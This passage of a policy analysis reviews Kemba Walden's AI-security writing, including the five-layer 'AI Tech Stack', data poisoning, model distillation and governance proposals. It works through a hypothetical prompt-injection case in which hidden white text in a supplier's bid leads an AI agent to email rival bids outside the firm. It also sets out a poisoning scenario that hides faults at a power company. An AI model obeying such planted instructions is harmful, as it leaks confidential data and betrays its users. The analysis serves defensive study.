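Old equipment is even harder to patch. In operational technology, the computers that run pumps, turbines and factory lines, an operator may have to halt a physical process to install an update. Panelists at the 2026 Aspen Cyber Summit in Washington put patch rates at 10 to 20% in some of these environments, according to *The 2026 Aspen Cyber Summit at Plaintext Speed* (hrbrmstr, 2026), a security blogger's digest of the session transcripts. The blogger pointed out that quick AI-written patches are little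 use to a water utility with a single part-time IT worker and no scheduled downtime to install them. AI cannot produce an official update for a controller whose maker has gone out of business. It could help the utility find the device and disconnect it from the internet, but someone still has to do that work and eventually pay for a replacement.

Walden and her co-authors treat legacy processes mainly as an obstacle to adopting AI, but many of those processes would still slow patches after adoption. Her testimony dealt with this better, because she asked for old systems to be replaced alongside the adoption of AI. Money may not be enough to achieve either. Panelists at the summit said that governance, procurement rules and staff time often hold local agencies back before money does. Walden had also asked for simpler procurement.

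Walden also spoke at the summit. Aspen Cyber Summit's *2026 Agenda* (2026) lists her on a panel about export controls and the screening of foreign technology. The blogger's account of that panel covers Chinese suppliers, advanced chips and the need to rebuild technical talent in government, but doesn't report her saying anything about defensive AI.

### From pilots to deployment

By September 2026 the government had moved past the pilots Walden had requested. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said officials were working with infrastructure operators to "get models deployed throughout sectors as quickly as possible" (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). Cairncross told chief executives to track the AI agents running in their systems and what those agents may access. He also wanted incentives to replace aging, unsupported systems,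 similar to Walden's request on tech debt.

This is closer to the October 2025 article, which emphasizes speed, than to her testimony. Speed is appealing when attackers can use the same models, but a pilot covers a limited number of sites and, if run well, compares the results with what happened before. Cairncross gave no figures on how many operators were using the models or how much faster they were patching, and Starks's report mentions neither shared datasets nor research on how staff work with AI.

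Cantwell and Rounds asked Clayton, who chairs the White House task force on AI, to start a "national cyber defense grand challenge". It would aim to show how AI can "cut the time from discovery of a critical vulnerability to effective protection". The 45 minutes in DARPA's contest ran only until a team submitted its patch.

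## Building security into AI systems

At a House hearing on 23 March 2023, Representative Nancy Mace asked Walden where AI fitted into the new cybersecurity strategy. Walden said she thought of AI security "in three buckets": data, computing power and algorithms. On data, she mentioned encryption and ways to analyze information without decrypting it, according to the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Unpacking the White House National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023). On computing power, she mentioned quantum research and the supply of chips. On algorithms, she only asked, "how do we think about that?"

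In June 2025, Walden and Devin Lynch published *The AI Tech Stack*, which divides AI systems into five layers and suggests safeguards for each. They wrote it for policymakers and security staff, and modeled their scheme on the layered diagrams engineers use to describe the internet. Lynch, a senior director at the Paladin Global Institute, had worked on carrying out the strategy at ONCD.

### From three parts to five

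Walden's three buckets match the "AI triad", which Ben Buchanan of Georgetown University set out for policymakers in 2020. In that account, machine learning systems use computing power to run algorithms that learn from data. Walden and Lynch think the triad was useful while AI was mostly a research subject but doesn't cover how organizations build, deploy and govern it now. For example, a hospital that buys an AI system also has to worry about the product its staff type into, who may use it and who answers for its mistakes. Walden and Lynch therefore keep the triad's three parts, as the data, model and infrastructure layers, and add an application layer and a governance layer.

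| Layer | What it includes | A risk | A safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The material a model learns from and works on | Data poisoning | Limits on who can reach the data |
| Model | The trained algorithms | Theft of the model | Access controls and secured interfaces |
| Infrastructure | Data centers, chips, networks, energy | Hijacking of computing resources | Existing standards, such as NIST's catalog of security controls |
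| Application | Chatbots, search tools, dashboards | Prompt injection | Cleaning of inputs and constant monitoring |
| Governance | Rules, protocols and responsibilities | An AI agent acting with no human check | Shared standards, written by industry |

The layers depend on one another. Walden and Lynch illustrate this with a poisoned dataset that corrupts a model, makes applications behave unpredictably and leads to a failure of governance. They give no details, but suppose, for example, that a power company trains a model to recognize faults from sensor records, and an attacker adds records that label one kind of fault as normal. The model learns the false label, so the control room's dashboard shows nothing wrong when that fault occurs. Operators trust the dashboard, as company procedures require, and the regulator first learns of the problem when the power goes out. The servers run normally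 throughout, so a security team that watched only the servers would have no reason for alarm.

The example is a good argument for looking at the whole system, but the data safeguards they recommend, which are encryption, access controls and masking (hiding sensitive details), don't fit it well. Encryption and masking, like the privacy rules in the 2023 strategy, do little against tampering. Access controls would stop an outsider from editing the company's stored records, but not from supplying false records that the company then stores safely.

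*The Governance Layer*, the Paladin Global Institute's second report on the subject, published in June 2026, improves on the first by treating integrity as a separate goal from confidentiality. It recommends tracking provenance, meaning where data came from. A company that knows the origin of each record can remove everything from a bad source once it discovers the problem. The institute calls provenance "a reliable tactic" for ensuring integrity, but this overstates its value, because an attacker may have tampered with a source that the company had good reason to trust.

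### Why data and models come first

Walden and Lynch consider the data and model layers "of chief importance". Poisoned data can damage a system at its source. Some attackers want to manipulate a model's outputs, some governments want access to the most advanced systems, and criminals want to steal valuable data and designs. They write that the other technical layers matter too, but many organizations already get good protection for their infrastructure from cloud providers and can extend it to AI.

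Events in 2026 support the argument for securing models. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. The Paladin Global Institute cites Anthropic's disclosure of distillation campaigns that involved over 16 million exchanges through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and a Google report of a campaign with more than 100,000 prompts. These campaigns also show a gap in the 2025 safeguards. A firewall would not have kept the copiers out, because they used accounts and asked questions as customers do. The developer has to recognize a suspicious pattern among millions of ordinary requests.

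Help Net Security's *Why CISOs need to understand the AI tech stack* advised corporate security chiefs with limited resources to start with data and models. That order suits companies that train models, but it is less obviously right for the much larger number that rent one. A company that rents a chatbot cannot inspect its training data or guard the developer's servers. It can decide which of its own files the chatbot may read and what the chatbot may do with them. Walden and Lynch might reply that those files also belong to the data layer, and the advice would then make sense, but a renter would be securing its data mostly through an application's settings.

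They also separate AI security, which defends AI systems against cyber threats and espionage "in all reasonably foreseeable instances", from responsible AI, which covers fairness, transparency and accountability. They consider both important but built the five layers for security. The distinction is useful because the two problems can occur separately and need different experts. A lender could protect its model from attack while the model rejects qualified applicants because of their race, and a fair model could still be easy to steal.

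Walden and Lynch do not keep strictly to the distinction. Their list of security risks includes biased results, made-up answers, superintelligence and AI sentience, none of which requires an attacker. A security team would have trouble using such a broad list to set the limits of its work.

### An agent with access to company files

Prompt injection is a hard case for both the priorities and the distinction. Suppose an engineering firm gives an AI agent access to its shared files and email to compare suppliers' bids. One supplier hides an instruction in white text in its bid, telling the agent to find the competing bids and send them to an outside address, and the agent follows it.

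Walden and Lynch list prompt injection under the application layer, and the hostile bid did come in through an application. But the model also failed to distinguish a document it was reading from an order by its user. The firm's access settings let one program both read confidential bids and write to strangers, and either a manager approved that arrangement or nobody asked one to. The hidden line was also data. Four of the five layers therefore had some part in the leak, and so did infrastructure if the access settings belong there. The label "application" identifies where the attack entered, which is not necessarily where the firm can best stop it. The firm can't retrain a rented model, so its best option is to change what the agent may do.

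To prevent prompt injection, Walden and Lynch recommend cleaning the data that goes into the system and monitoring it continuously. They also recommend gateways that control traffic to the AI system, access controls based on a user's role, and encryption of web traffic. Encryption doesn't stop prompt injection, since the hostile bid arrives intact over a secure connection. Cleaning works best when dangerous input looks unusual, but a hostile instruction can be an ordinary, polite sentence. If a filter caught 99% of hostile documents and its misses were independent, an attacker who sent 200 different ones would have an 87% chance of getting at least one through. Monitoring helps if it holds back the outgoing email, but an alert a minute after the email is sent can only help the firm identify what it lost.

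Role-based access is the most useful item on the list if the firm gives the agent a narrower role than the employee it works for. An agent that can't email outsiders can't leak the bids that way, even if the model is completely fooled. This is less convenient for the firm, which probably also wanted the agent to write to suppliers.

The 2026 evidence favors limits of this kind over filters. Vassilev's objection that guardrails can't stop every hostile prompt applies to filters too. The Paladin Global Institute's 2026 primer doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but it warns that a single misconfigured agent could expose millions of records, including private messages and the credentials that programs use to log in to one another. The institute wants AI agents to have audit trails, ways for people to question a decision, and "behavioral boundaries with automated detection of violations".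 A rule that no file leaves the company without a person's approval would be such a boundary, and ordinary software can enforce it regardless of the model's output. The institute also warns that "kill switches" give false confidence, and in this case the firm would have used one only after the email had been sent.

The arguments from Vassilev and the institute are enough to conclude that the 2025 safeguards would not reliably prevent the leak, though strict permissions could keep it small. Neither gives measured failure rates, so the firm can't learn from them how often its agent would be fooled.

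The case also involves both security and responsible AI. The leak is a security matter because an attacker caused it. If the agent had sent out the same bids because an employee had set it up badly, there would have been no attack to defend against, but the harm and the repair would have been the same. The losing bidders would then ask who owes them compensation, which is a question of accountability.

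### The report's recommendations

The second half of Walden and Lynch's report is more about national strategy than technology. They want the United States to invest in innovation, become independent in semiconductors, secure its energy supply and write a comprehensive AI strategy, and they argue that none of these will succeed without the others. They ask officials, security staff, investors and companies to "use the same words" when they discuss AI. They also apply the secure-by-design principle to AI, and predict that companies that build security in early will deploy products faster and win more confidence from customers. They give no figures to support this prediction. It is plausible for a bank, whose customers and regulators may insist on security, but less so for a start-up racing a rival to release the same feature.

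Walden and Devin Lynch promoted the report on two podcasts in July 2025. CSIS's *AI Competition and Security* quotes one of them, without saying which, as complaining of "a tangled mess around not just securing our infrastructure" but also competition for its parts. A week later, according to the summary in CyberScoop's *Kemba Walden and Devin Lynch on securing the AI Stack*, they discussed data poisoning, the copying of models, whether current security standards are adequate, and the duties of cloud providers. That October, Walden and her co-authors at the World Economic Forum again called for securing the AI stack, this time before AGI arrives.

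### The governance layer

In 2025 Walden and Lynch called governance the least mature layer and gave it a few paragraphs. The institute gave it a primer of its own on 9 June 2026. Walden led the work, but the institute is the named author. It defines the layer as the institutions, rules and processes that set goals for AI systems, assign responsibility and check performance, and divides it into four parts:

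- Protocols are technical safeguards inside the system, such as automatic detection of risks and designs that fail safely.
- Principles cover ethics, including individual rights and fairness. The institute wants developers to test models in isolation before using them where mistakes are costly.
- Policy means shared frameworks for managing risk, above all NIST's voluntary framework for AI.
- Law sets the minimum, by defining what AI systems must not do.

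Fairness is now part of the same structure, so the institute has largely dropped the 2025 separation between AI security and responsible AI. That seems reasonable for governance, because a company's board has to answer for both.

The Paladin Global Institute's main recommendation is that Congress "legislate for understanding first". Congress would begin by giving a legal basis and a budget to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would map risks across the layers. Agencies issuing major new rules would explain which layers the rules affect, and the Justice Department would report each year on conflicts between state and federal law. Congress would decide only after these steps which matters need a national minimum and where to override the states. The institute also proposes certification of high-risk models before release, mandatory reporting of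 serious incidents, a national standard for privacy and data security, and common terms and test methods with the European Union.

The institute cites figures from the security company Palo Alto Networks to argue for constant oversight. In the fastest 25% of intrusions in 2025, attackers stole data within 72 minutes, down from nearly five hours the year before. The institute concludes that rules on annual or multi-year cycles can't keep up. But its own plan puts studies and annual reports ahead of the main decisions, so it is slow by the same measure. The comparison is also a little misleading, because regulators don't have to respond within 72 minutes if a lasting rule has already made companies limit what each program can reach.

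CAISI would also have two conflicting jobs. The institute wants it to set standards and to investigate serious AI incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes. CAISI would therefore sometimes have to report that its own standards had failed, whereas the NTSB can criticize aviation rules freely partly because another agency writes them.

The institute also states that the US Constitution's free speech protection covers algorithms, so any law on them must be narrow. It cites *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, but that case was about how social media companies select and arrange posts, and the court did not decide whether an AI model is speech. If the institute is right, Congress would have the least room to act on models, one of the two layers that Walden and Lynch rank highest.

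The most detailed published response came a week later from David Hoffman, a professor at Duke University. His *Accountability and Governance Are the Foundations of Trust in AI* (2026) supports the main recommendations and bases them on accountability. He argues that organizations should have to assess the risks they create, reduce them and prove to a regulator that their methods work. The usual alternative, in which a company publishes a notice and the customer agrees to it, puts the work on the wrong person. He writes that no consumer can judge from a model's documentation whether its developer trained it responsibly, and that no small business can audit the suppliers behind the AI in its accounting software. Walden made a very similar complaint in 2023 about asking her mother to watch for malicious links.

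Hoffman is more pessimistic than the institute about Congress, which he says "appears unable to deliver" a privacy law. He expects states and cities to act instead and wants them to harmonize their approaches. If he is right, the plan's first step may never happen, and companies will keep facing the patchwork of state rules that the institute hoped to avoid. His support is not independent, since he discloses that he reviewed the first report and that Paladin Capital Group helps fund a cybersecurity leadership program connected with his work.

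### Walden on regulation

Walden's statements on regulation since 2023 give context for the institute's proposals for law. At the strategy's launch she wanted "light regulation, that is targeted, but no lighter", according to the CSIS transcript. Three weeks later she told the House Oversight Committee that the government should raise minimum security requirements in every critical infrastructure sector, but not regulate any sector so heavily that companies spent their money on compliance instead of security. She also thought it would be "nice" if the firms that assemble software were liable for what is in it. By August she was calling regulation "another tool".

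In the 2025 report, Walden and Lynch instead want AI governance to move "beyond rigid regulation" toward flexible protocols, and write that "industry-crafted interoperable standards should lead". They do not propose liability or mandatory minimums for AI. A year later, the institute again proposed both, and wrote that liability for developers, deployers and distributors "should be pursued in earnest in the age of AI".

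Walden's position seems to have changed between 2023 and 2025, at least on AI. In 2023 she wanted the government to set minimum requirements, and in 2025 she wanted industry to lead. In the 2025 report, Walden and Lynch present the internet's basic protocols as a model for AI, including the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between networks. At the 2023 launch, Anne Neuberger, a White House colleague who shared the stage with Walden, had said of such protocols that "a voluntary approach to securing those is inadequate". The Paladin Global Institute moved closer to Neuberger's view in 2026, when it blamed the internet's insecurity partly on early designs that left out governance. By 2025 Walden had also moved from an office that could press for regulation to an institute founded by an investor, and a new administration was less interested in imposing rules. Either of these could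 explain a change of tone, but they don't prove that there was one.

Walden's views on regulation can be read as consistent, because she and Lynch criticized *rigid* regulation, and she had asked from the start for flexible rules made together with industry. In March 2023 she said the strategy would "reward those who seriously invest in cybersecurity" (Mitchell, 2023, *Walden emphasizes harmonized regulation, fostering innovation as key features of cyber strategy*). In March 2025, three months before the report on the stack, she was still asking for common requirements. She said that once officials had removed duplicate rules, they could make sure "every enterprise, has similar controls for solving similar problems" (Livesay, 2025, *Former acting NCD Walden highlights potential action on cyber regulatory harmonization*). A preference for industry standards also doesn't rule out law, since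 a regulator can enforce a standard that industry wrote.

Walden still seems to want few rules, applied equally to everyone and written with the companies that must follow them. But the 2025 report departs from her earlier position because it leaves open whether any company would have to follow the standards that industry wrote. The 2026 primer is weaker evidence that she has returned to that position, since it is the Paladin Global Institute's text. In her own statement in the institute's press release, she asks for "a clear governance strategy" and doesn't mention law.

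Under the 2025 approach, the engineering firm with the leaking agent could ignore an industry standard on agents' permissions and accept the risk. Under the 2026 proposals, if regulators counted the agent as high-risk, the firm might have to report the leak, and either the firm or the agent's developer might have to pay for the damage.
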